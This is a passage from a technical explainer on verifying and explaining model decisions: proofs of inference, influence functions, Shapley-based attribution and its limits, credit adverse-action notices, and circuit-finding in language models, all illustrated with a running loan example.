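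The time needed to produce these proofs has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and puts the cost of a request of that length at 6.4 cents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token.

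| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| One proof covers | a whole reply, including random choices | by default, one token |
| Computing time, compared with running the model | 41–50 times | about 72–94 times |
| Size of proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core | 19 seconds | about 21 seconds |
| Hides the weights | no | yes |

The two teams compared their provers with different software for running the models, so the computing times are only roughly comparable.

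Both systems prove a computation slightly different from the one a normal server runs. Because the results of ordinary floating-point arithmetic depend on the order of addition, Solberg replaces the model with a whole-number version that fixes every rounding step. In a test on Wikipedia text, this version and the original 32-billion-parameter model agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The proof is exact for the whole-number version, so it covers a customer's answer only if the provider serves that version.

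Song considers this a fundamental weakness and proposes checking random samples of the ordinary computation, with some allowance for rounding. A provider could then keep its usual software, but the default settings would let it skip almost half the computation without failing the check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also uses samples. Its method commits to a whole trace in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only the values along a path through the network. An earlier system needed 388 seconds for a full proof of Llama-2-7B. For most commercial decisions, spot checks like these seem more realistic than a full proof of every answer.

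Suppose the lender commits to its loan neuron, keeps the weights secret and attaches a valid proof to the refusal. The applicant can be sure that the lender used the committed formula and didn't invent a stricter one for this case. But the proof doesn't show whether debt counted more than income, or whether debt counted at all. The proof would be just as valid if the formula used the applicant's race.

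### From the weights back to the training data

The arithmetic record includes the weights but doesn't show where they came from. Someone chose the rule engine's limit of 24,000 for a low income, but if the lender's neuron learned its weights from past loans, no one chose the weight of 2 for debt. Tracing the origin of that weight requires looking at those loans.

The direct method is to remove one loan from the training data, train the model again and see whether the decision changes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this straightforward but impractical, since it means retraining for every example. *Influence functions* estimate the result instead. They give each training example an importance of 1, where 0 would mean leaving it out, and calculate how fast the model's output changes as that importance moves slightly away from 1. They then assume that the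 output would keep changing at the same rate all the way to 0. If f is the output and wᵢ is the importance of example i:

> predicted change from removing example i = −∂f/∂wᵢ

Suppose a simple model estimates an applicant's risk of default as the share of past borrowers who defaulted, and 25 out of 100 did. For each defaulter, the rate of change is (1 − 0.25)/100, or 0.75 percentage points. The method therefore predicts that removing one defaulter would lower the estimated risk from 25% to 24.25%, which is close to the true figure of 24 out of 99, or 24.24%. If all 25 defaulters are removed, adding up the separate effects gives a risk of 6.25%, but the true figure is zero. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that adding up scores for single examples ignores how the examples interact.

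For a neural network, even the rate of change is hard to calculate, because an example that alters the weights at one step of training affects every later step. Most methods approximate it, but *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates it exactly by working backwards through the whole training run. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining the model and comparing its real performance on test examples with the prediction. They repeated this for many random selections. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a small language model in the last stage of its training, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing.

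This is strong evidence that influence estimates can work under favourable conditions. The predictions got worse as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, for the same reason as in the borrower example. Tracing each test example takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, which would be impractical for the largest models. The training run must also be repeatable, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, because otherwise retraining gives a different model even with no data removed.

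*LoRIF* (2026) reports a test on single examples, which is closer to what someone tracing a decision would want. The test used 2,550 small training runs, 50 with all the data and 2,500 with one example missing. LoGRA, an earlier method, scored only about 0.36 for agreement with the measured effects of removing an example. With methods of that quality, a lender could not credibly tell an applicant which past loans had led to a refusal.

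### Exact values without names

A rule trace and a network's arithmetic can both be exact, but a person can usually do more with a line of the rule trace. If the line is "debt is high, because 14,000 is more than half of 21,000", the applicant can compare both figures with a bank statement and object if one is wrong. The loan neuron is just as easy to check, because each of its inputs is a named fact and the total is computed directly from them.

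This changes when the network has a middle layer. Suppose the lender replaces its neuron with two neurons that feed a third. One calculates 0.3L + 0.8J + 0.5D, the other calculates 0.7L + 0.2J + 1.5D, and the third adds their results and refuses the loan if the total is at least 2. The sum is still L + J + 2D, so every applicant gets the same decision as before. For the refused applicant, the record now contains the values 1.6 and 2.4. Both are correct, but no one could check either value against a single fact in the applicant's file, because each combines income, job and debt.

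In this tiny network, a reader can multiply out the weights and recover the old formula. Real networks have many layers, and the function that each neuron applies to its sum generally prevents anyone from merging the layers into one short formula. A complete record would still give the exact value of every neuron, and an investigator could change an input and rerun the network as often as they liked. But they couldn't learn from the record alone which inputs to change, or how the thousands of values that changed along with the decision were related to it.

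A reader could spot Robodebt's error because every figure in its trace was labelled. A neural network trained on past debt decisions might have learned to average incomes similarly. Its trace would have contained the same error spread over many unlabelled values, and a reviewer could have missed it even after years of reading.

The difference is one of degree, since a solver can also produce values without names, like the auxiliary variable in the clinic's proof. But a program could trace that variable back to a constraint the clinic had written. Neural networks come with no such list of meanings, so researchers have to look for them, usually in *circuits*, larger parts of a network that seem to do a job someone can name.

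## Scores that divide a prediction among its inputs

The values inside a neural network rarely have names, so *attribution* methods explain its output using the inputs, which usually do. They score each input by how much it contributed, so a lender could tell an applicant how much of a refusal came from debt and how much from income.

The best-known scores come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. To apply this to a decision, a program starts from a *baseline*, a reference case such as an applicant with no problems, and changes its facts one at a time to the real applicant's. It credits each fact with the resulting change in output. This credit depends on the order of the changes, so the program averages it over every possible order. The average is the fact's *Shapley value*.

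The refused applicant has a low income (L), a recent job (J) and high debt (D), and the lender refuses when (L ∧ J) ∨ D is true. Let a refusal count as 1 and a loan as 0. Starting from a baseline with all three facts false, the output changes to 1 at these points:

| Order of switching | Fact that brings about the refusal |
|---|---|
| L, J, D | J |
| J, L, D | L |
| L, D, J | D |
| J, D, L | D |
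| D, L, J | D |
| D, J, L | D |

Debt brings about the refusal in four of the six orders, so its score is 2/3. Income and job get 1/6 each. The scores add up to 1, which is exactly the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's. Researchers call this property *completeness*. If φᵢ is the score of input i, x is the case and b is the baseline:

> φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(b)

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced another complete method, *integrated gradients*, for neural networks. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to the real case, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each input on the way:

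> φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (slope of f for input i at the point b + t(x − b)) dt

The loan policy jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope, but the smooth formula D + LJ − LJD agrees with it for all eight possible applicants. At a fraction t of the way along the line, the formula's slope is 1 − t² for debt and t − t² for both income and job. Integrating these slopes from 0 to 1 again gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, although the two methods can disagree on other functions.

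Different sets of scores can add up to the same exact total. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that completeness holds for any path from the baseline to the case. A path that raises debt first gives debt the whole 1, while one that raises income, then job, then debt gives it all to job. Choosing the straight line therefore needs further justification. The original paper claimed its method was unique in certain ways, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, later gave sets of conditions that single it out.

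### Two lenders with the same scores

The applicant has to pay off the debt and also fix the income or the job. An applicant who took the scores as advice might only pay off the debt, because it scored 2/3 while the income and the job scored 1/6 each, and this would fail.

Suppose a second lender refuses only people who have high debt *and* at least one of the other problems. It also refuses the same applicant, and the same calculation gives 2/3 for debt and 1/6 each for income and job. At this lender, however, paying off the debt would be enough to get the loan. Both sets of scores are exact, but nobody could tell from them which lender sent the letter.

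### Choosing what to compare with

The scores also depend on the baseline. At the first lender, the refused applicant could receive any of these:

| Comparison | L | J | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with none of the problems | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| An approved applicant whose only problem is a low income | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The average of all eight possible applicants | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/24 | 3/8 |

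Income's score drops to zero in the second row because both applicants have a low income, so income can't explain why the lender treated them differently. Similarly, if the baseline is a black image, integrated gradients gives every black pixel in a picture a score of zero, even if the network recognised the object by its black parts.

The third row follows the approach of SHAP, the most popular attribution tool. A model needs a value for every input, so SHAP leaves inputs out by averaging the output over the values they could take. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the overall average output.

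When inputs are correlated, the scores depend heavily on which average the program uses. Suppose a model uses only debt, but the file also lists postcodes, and the people with high debt are exactly those who live in one postcode. If the program averages over realistic applicants, knowing the postcode is as informative as knowing the debt, so each gets half the credit, even though the model ignores the postcode. If the program varies the two independently, the postcode correctly gets zero, but this requires testing combinations that never occur, where a learned model may behave erratically.

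Correlation also makes rankings unstable, because two models trained on the same data may predict equally well while relying on different features from a correlated group. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under these conditions no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging the scores over many models makes them more stable, but it no longer ranks the features within a correlated group.

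*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and recommends publishing those assumptions with the scores. In the loan example, this would mean showing at least the reference applicant beside the scores.

### When scores are no better than guessing

The two lenders illustrate a general problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

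A case with one input shows why this causes trouble. Suppose a network estimates risk from debt alone, giving 20% for no debt and 50% for a debt of 14,000. Completeness requires the score for debt to be 30 points. That score depends only on the risks at those two debts, so it would be the same whether the risk was still rising at 14,000 or had peaked at 10,000 and was falling.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of inputs. Under two assumptions, a model can combine any behaviour near the case with any score. The first assumption is that the input can vary continuously around the case and the baseline includes some values outside the range in question. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further away, as moderately sized neural networks are.

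Suppose someone uses the scores to judge whether more debt would raise or lower the risk. Let the specificity be their chance of being right about a model where it raises the risk, and the sensitivity their chance of being right about one where it lowers it, each for the hardest model of that kind. The theorem states:

> specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin already achieves the limit of 0.5 for both. The same limit applies to judging whether an input has any effect, yet researchers do rely on scores for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

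The theorem concerns the hardest possible models, which training might rarely produce. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect on the network's output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the case sometimes did much better. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

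These networks were small, but the results suggest that the theorem matters in practice. The scores may still be right about what they measure, which is a contrast with a baseline that may be far away. To find out what a small change would do, a person can make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a model's response to a group of ten inputs over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly. For a lender's model, that many runs would take very little computing.

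### Irrelevant inputs with high scores

SHAP has also drawn criticism from the researchers who developed formal sufficient reasons. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give this model as an example:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, input 1 guarantees the output, so changing input 2 alone cannot alter it. But SHAP's definition gives input 1 a score of 0 and input 2 a score of 0.25. The average output is 0.75. Fixing input 1 first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing input 2 first raises it to 1.25, and fixing input 1 afterwards lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and loss cancel out, so input 1 scores 0. The two scores still add up to the difference between the output and the average, 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

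Other examples come from more ordinary models. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree where the input with the largest score, ignoring sign, belongs to no minimal sufficient reason. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in true-or-false functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues add examples of models whose output changes smoothly, as a neural network's does.

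Defenders of SHAP have mostly pointed to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote one team of users who acknowledge the criticism but cite the tool's "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of the paper behind it. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour. This is fair, but a better defence is that SHAP's scores measure how far learning a fact moves the average output, and in the example input 2 does move it. Many people wrongly read a score of 0 as "this input made no difference to this case".

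The critics also want to keep Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) keeps the averaging over orders but changes the quantity being divided. A set of facts now counts as 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. Under this definition, input 1 gets the full score of 1 and input 2 gets 0.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked inputs under the old and new scores on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about irises to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which overstates the results for the simplest datasets. The disagreement doesn't prove that the new scores are better, but the new scores give an input zero only if it is irrelevant.

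They would not help the loan applicant, however, because the repaired scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 at both lenders, even though different sets of facts guarantee a refusal at each.

### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

A lender could test the many possible scores for one decision and keep the most faithful, but the result would depend on the test. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common measures. In the formulas, s is the model's score for its decision, φ is the list of attributions, I is a change subtracted from the input, and R is the set of inputs the explanation marks as important.

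| Measure | Formula | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² | low |
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(x with only R kept) | low |
| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x with R removed) | high |

Infidelity tests whether the attributions predict how much the score will drop after the inputs change. The other two quantify the tests that gave conflicting results for "high debt", one of which keeps only the chosen inputs while the other removes them.

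Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four inputs and a score of 20, then rate three explanations of the same output. To measure infidelity, they reset one input at a time. For the other two measures, R is the set of the two inputs with the highest attributions.

| Attributions for inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
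| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one measure, and any two measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of every single change, but keeping only its top two inputs leaves a score of 1 out of 20.

Each formula correctly computes a different quantity, so better measurement can't settle the disagreement between them. Shanklin and colleagues describe any such measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published measures in this form. The form covers only tests that alter the inputs, and would need a further component for tests that intervene inside a network. Someone choosing a measure then has to justify each of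 the three choices by the explanation's purpose.

### How one bank would choose its reasons

American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, so they need a way to select those reasons. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. A model estimates each applicant's chance of default, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above a threshold. The procedure then picks a reference applicant whom the bank would approve, uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' predictions among the input factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

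The researchers demonstrated the method on simulated data for 50,000 customers, using a neural network and a refusal threshold of 25%. Their reference applicant was at the 75th percentile on every input and had a 1.6% chance of default. One refused applicant had a 29.4% chance. A short credit history accounted for about 59% of the difference between the two applicants' chances, and recent credit inquiries for 36%, so these would be the stated reasons for the refusal.

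Those shares are for groups of inputs. The file contained overlapping measures of the same thing, such as three for late payments, and Nair and colleagues combined them to get clearer reasons. Grouping can change the other scores too. For a second applicant, it raised the share of credit history from 26.5% to 30.2%, although that history had not changed. A group may also be too broad to help. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a high score for revolving credit doesn't reveal whether the problem is heavy use, a large balance or a low limit.

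Shanklin and colleagues accept the general approach but question the choice of reference. A notice should explain why the bank refused someone instead of approving them, and help that person qualify or correct a mistake. Both aims favour a comparison with somebody who only just qualified. The first applicant's figures support this. The model works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. On that scale, the applicant was 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the threshold. Inquiries accounted for 1.17, so the applicant would probably have been approved without them, even though short credit history was at the top of the list.

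The bank could fix this easily, because the procedure allows a closer reference. Factors that act together are harder to handle. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short history and heavy use of credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between short history and heavy use, so a notice that gives two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would remove the whole 4. If the record of heavy use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

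Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case, but it would give every factor a score of zero for the first lender's applicant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of a notice can narrow the choice of measure, and that here it favours a reference near the threshold but does not settle how to treat joint effects. A bank that wants applicants to catch errors could add contrastive explanations to the notice. These would list heavy use of credit by itself whenever correcting it alone could reverse the refusal.

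## Circuits as explanations of a network's internal computation

Scores for the inputs do not show how a network turned those inputs into an output. To find out, researchers look for a *circuit*, a part of the network claimed to carry out a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers. If they had a circuit for each behaviour, they could name many of the unlabelled values in the network's arithmetic record.

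Their main tool is *patching*, which means replacing some of a network's internal values to see what the output depends on. The lender's three-neuron network is small enough to patch by hand. For the refused applicant, the first two neurons produce 1.6 and 2.4, and the third refuses the loan because these add up to at least 2. For an applicant with no problems, the first two neurons would both produce 0.

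If an investigator replaces the 1.6 with 0, the total is 2.4 and the lender still refuses the loan. If the investigator instead replaces the 2.4 with 0, the total is 1.6 and the applicant gets the loan. The refusal depends on the second neuron and, as far as this test can show, not on the first.

### How researchers find a circuit

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, sets out the usual procedure for language models:

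1. Choose a behaviour, collect prompts that bring it out, and choose a score for how strongly the model shows it.
2. Divide the model into components and connections. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often use for this work, has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 layers of ordinary neurons. About 32,000 connections join them.
3. Patch the connections and remove those that hardly affect the score. The rest is the circuit.

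To test the result, researchers replace the values of everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still behaves in the same way.

If *s* is the score, the effect of a component is a simple difference:

> effect = *s*(normal run) − *s*(run with the component's values replaced)

Measuring this for 32,000 connections one by one is slow. A popular shortcut estimates each effect by multiplying the change in a connection's value by the slope of the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from November, explains that this takes two ordinary runs and one backward calculation for all the connections together, but can miss effects that several connections produce jointly. Khadka has also trained a program on twelve behaviours to do the pruning, and it found circuits for seven new ones without further training. The program automates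 only the search, so a person still has to work out what each component does.

The result of the final test depends on the replacement values. Suppose the investigator proposes the second neuron alone as the circuit for the lender's whole policy. If the investigator holds the first neuron at 0, the network makes its usual decision for only five of the eight possible applicants. If the investigator holds it at its average, 0.8, the network makes its usual decision for seven. It wrongly approves the eighth, who has a low income and a recent job but acceptable debt. So a circuit can give the right decision in seven cases out of eight and still omit one of the lender's two reasons for refusing a loan.

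### The circuit for names in GPT-2

The classic example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences.

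The researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on one of these sentences but replaced a single head's direct contribution to the output with its value from the same sentence containing three unrelated names. This replacement made a large difference for a few heads in the last layers. The researchers then patched the routes into those heads to find out what determined the name they copied, and continued in this way towards the start of the sentence. They found 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this to steer the last group, the "name movers", away from "John". The name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

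Wang and colleagues judged this circuit by three criteria, defined using F, M and C. F is the average lead, in log-odds, of the correct name over the other one. M is the whole model, and C is the circuit running alone, with every other head fixed at an average value.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should do the task as well as the model, so F(C) should be close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** the two should stay alike when they lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K).
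- **Minimality:** the circuit should contain nothing irrelevant. For every head, there should be some set K such that removing the head makes a clear difference once K is gone.

Faithfulness here is narrower than in Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. It compares outputs and does not directly test whether the researchers described the heads correctly.

F(M) was 3.56 and F(C) was 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit that Wang and colleagues built for comparison did about as well, which is why they wanted the other two criteria. Models often contain redundant components. When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the lead fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads that normally do something else took over the copying. Someone who patched the name movers and looked only at the output might have concluded that they hardly mattered.

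The circuit includes eight of these backup heads but still fails the completeness test. There are about 67 million possible sets K, too many to check, so the researchers tried random sets, whole groups, and sets that a program had chosen to make the circuit and the model differ. The first two kinds revealed little difference, but the third produced a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the original lead. The circuit did better on minimality, as every head contributed at least 1% of the lead in some setting.

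A larger omission is the layers of ordinary neurons, which kept running in all these tests. The model can't do the task when every such layer after the first is disabled. The 87% is therefore the combined result of the 26 heads and many neurons that nobody had explained.

Still, the account led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should make it wrongly answer "John" more often. The model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time when the extra sentence repeated "Mary", compared with 0.4% when it repeated "John". Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

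### Features and attribution graphs

An explanation in terms of attention heads and whole layers is coarse, but one in terms of single neurons is often harder to read, because a neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite a layer's values as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary, hoping that each feature stands for something a person can name. This second network can be a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the layer's output from that same output, or a transcoder, which predicts the output from the layer's input and so can replace the layer.

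In 2025 Anthropic's researchers built a *replacement model* by substituting transcoders for all the layers of ordinary neurons in a language model and keeping its attention heads. A program can then draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt. The points in the graph are active features, and the arrows show how strongly one feature directly affects another. The strength of an arrow is the source feature's activity multiplied by how much its output adds to the target's input. In the best-known example, a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph has a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin.

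The transcoders never match the original layers perfectly, so the graph includes the differences as *error terms*, extra points with a value but no meaning. These make the arithmetic add up exactly to the real model's output, but the larger they are, the less the graph explains.

Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a good graph is incomplete, because the method holds the attention heads' patterns fixed. The graph shows what information a head moved from one word to another, but not why the head attended to that word. Barez and colleagues add that a raw graph can have so many points and arrows that someone has to prune or group them before anyone can understand it. Whoever prunes the graph has some influence over the resulting explanation.

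### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network whose own neurons behave like features. OpenAI's researchers did this in November 2025 by forcing most of a model's weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections and makes the circuits compact enough to inspect. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead limited how many neurons can be active. Their model, trained on simple children's stories, has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, and only the eight most active neurons in each layer can pass on a value at each step.

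Researchers measured how readable the neurons were by having a language model describe a neuron from texts that activated it, then use the description to guess which other texts would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for chance.

The circuits are also small. Given a story in which hungry Jack goes looking for something, the model gives "eat" a 98% probability of being the next word. Keeping eleven neurons and setting all the others to zero preserves 95% of that probability. These include neurons that respond to words such as "looking for something", one that responds to a character being hungry, and several that promote verbs. For 14 of 15 other prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to meet the same standard. The median was 12 neurons.

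A person could read an explanation of that length in a minute, which is a real improvement on the names circuit. However, it omits the attention heads, and removing the eleven neurons still leaves about a fifth of the original probability, so other neurons can do part of the job. The sparse model is easier to read, but it needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the ordinary one. It is also a very small model that represents few concepts, and how many extra neurons this approach would need at the size of a commercial model is unknown.

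Because the sparse model's real units are known, Korznikov and colleagues could also check how well the usual methods recover them. They gave a transcoder the right number of features and trained it on one layer. On average, the learned feature closest to a neuron had a similarity of 0.71 to that neuron's true output, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the sparse autoencoder, the average was 0.47. These results are a reason for caution about features in ordinary models, where the real units are unknown and a feature with a convincing name may only roughly correspond to anything the model uses.

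### How larger models learn from examples in a prompt

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) describes what is probably the most thorough circuit of 2026. Gao and Gao studied three models with three to four billion parameters each, roughly 30 times the size of GPT-2 small. The prompt lists short sentences with made-up labels, for example "bar" after every complaint and "foo" after every compliment, and ends with a new sentence. The model has to label the new sentence, and it can't have memorised the answer because the labels mean nothing.

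In this account, about twenty heads in the middle layers store the type of each sentence in the prompt at the position of its label. Around ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the new sentence's type with the stored types and copy the labels that match. This mostly happens only if some label has appeared twice. Another two dozen "brake" heads counteract the model's tendency to favour the most recent label.

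The researchers tested each step by patching between pairs of prompts that differed in one place. When they replaced a complaint with a compliment but kept its label, the correct answer's lead fell by 2.87 in log-odds. Patching only the stored sentence types in nine of the upper layers produced 2.35 of that fall. Replacing the complaint with another complaint of the same length changed the lead by 0.08. The answer therefore depends on the sentence's type and hardly at all on its wording.

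Gao and Gao also divided the model's answer among its components. The output is a sum of contributions from the heads and layers, and the contributions they calculated added up to within about 0.05 of the model's own lead. They point out that this agreement is an accounting identity and doesn't test faithfulness. Any correct list of contributions adds up, just as very different sets of Shapley values can have the same total.

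For a real test they kept the heads in their account and replaced the output of every other head at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. These are the results for one of the models, with rare words as labels:

| Heads kept | Replacement for the rest | Correct label's lead | Lead with random heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | none | 1.14 | – |
| 67 named heads | averages from ordinary text | −0.79 | −0.83 |
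| 79 named heads | values from a similar prompt | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 189 named heads | values from a similar prompt | 2.40 | 0.16 |

With averages from ordinary text, the named heads do no better than random ones, because the replacement values are unlike anything the late layers normally receive. With values from similar prompts, a slightly larger set of heads keeps about 60% of the lead. The choice of similar prompts also matters. An early version of the test mixed prompts with different pairs of labels, which moved some results by as much as 1.

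In the last row, 189 heads, about a sixth of the total, do the task better than the whole model, partly because the test disables other heads that would otherwise reduce the lead. Gao and Gao therefore consider the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But Wang and colleagues asked for a circuit that *matches* the model, and the circuit's lead of 2.40 is more than double the model's 1.14. The result shows that these heads are enough to get the right answer, not that they reproduce how confident the model is, which would matter if a lender refused everyone above a certain score.

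The lead also can't be attributed to any single head in the circuit. Disabling any one head lowers the lead by at most 0.14, while disabling twenty of the copying heads together lowers it by 0.74. When the labels are meaningful, the circuit explains only part of the lead. With the labels "animal" and "food", about half of the lead comes from the examples in the prompt. The rest comes from what the words mean, and the circuit doesn't include that part.

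### Several circuits for one network

Suppose a circuit passes every test of faithfulness. Someone else might find a different one that passes too. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network has six components:

- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 otherwise.
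- v₆ always outputs 0.

The network combines them with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of components output 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel out, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network's output always equals x₂. Each of these circuits gives the same output as the network for every input:

| Circuit | Why someone could call it minimal |
|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | at least one component, v₁, is indispensable |
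| v₁, v₂, v₃ | removing any single component breaks it |
| v₂, v₄ | removing any component or group of components breaks it |
| v₁ | no faithful circuit is smaller |

Removing v₂ and v₃ together from the second circuit leaves only v₁, which still works perfectly, so the circuit is not as minimal as it first appears. The last two circuits have no components in common. One passes x₂ straight to the output, and the other mixes x₁ into x₂ and then removes x₁.

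Deleting facts one at a time is enough to find a minimal sufficient reason for a loan decision, because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when a fact is added. Adding a component to a faithful circuit, however, can make it unfaithful. Here v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂, so a program that deletes components one at a time can get stuck on the second circuit.

A trained network can also have many circuits and interpretations that fit it equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then listed every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logical operations.

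There are so many interpretations because a neuron's values rarely have a natural cutoff between "on" and "off". For example, a neuron might output 0, 0.5 or 1 when none, one or both of its inputs are on. It computes OR if 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if 0.5 counts as "off". Both readings fit all the data, and the choice between them affects how a reader must interpret every later neuron.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. None of their networks had just one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which suggests that performing more tasks leaves less room for alternatives, but there was no clear further decline after four tasks. Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, but the researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple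 explanations to disappear at that size should have to show why.

They leave open whether having several circuits for one network is a problem. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, several circuits might be equally acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. The refused applicant also has two minimal sufficient reasons, both true, but a sufficient reason is only meant to guarantee the outcome, whereas a circuit is supposed to show how the network computed it. An auditor who is told that a neuron computes "and" and a colleague who is told that it computes "or" will expect different results from a new kind of case.

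### What a faithfulness score can hide

A high score can also come from two mechanisms mixed together. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) combined two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object was in which box, in an eight-billion-parameter model.

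| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
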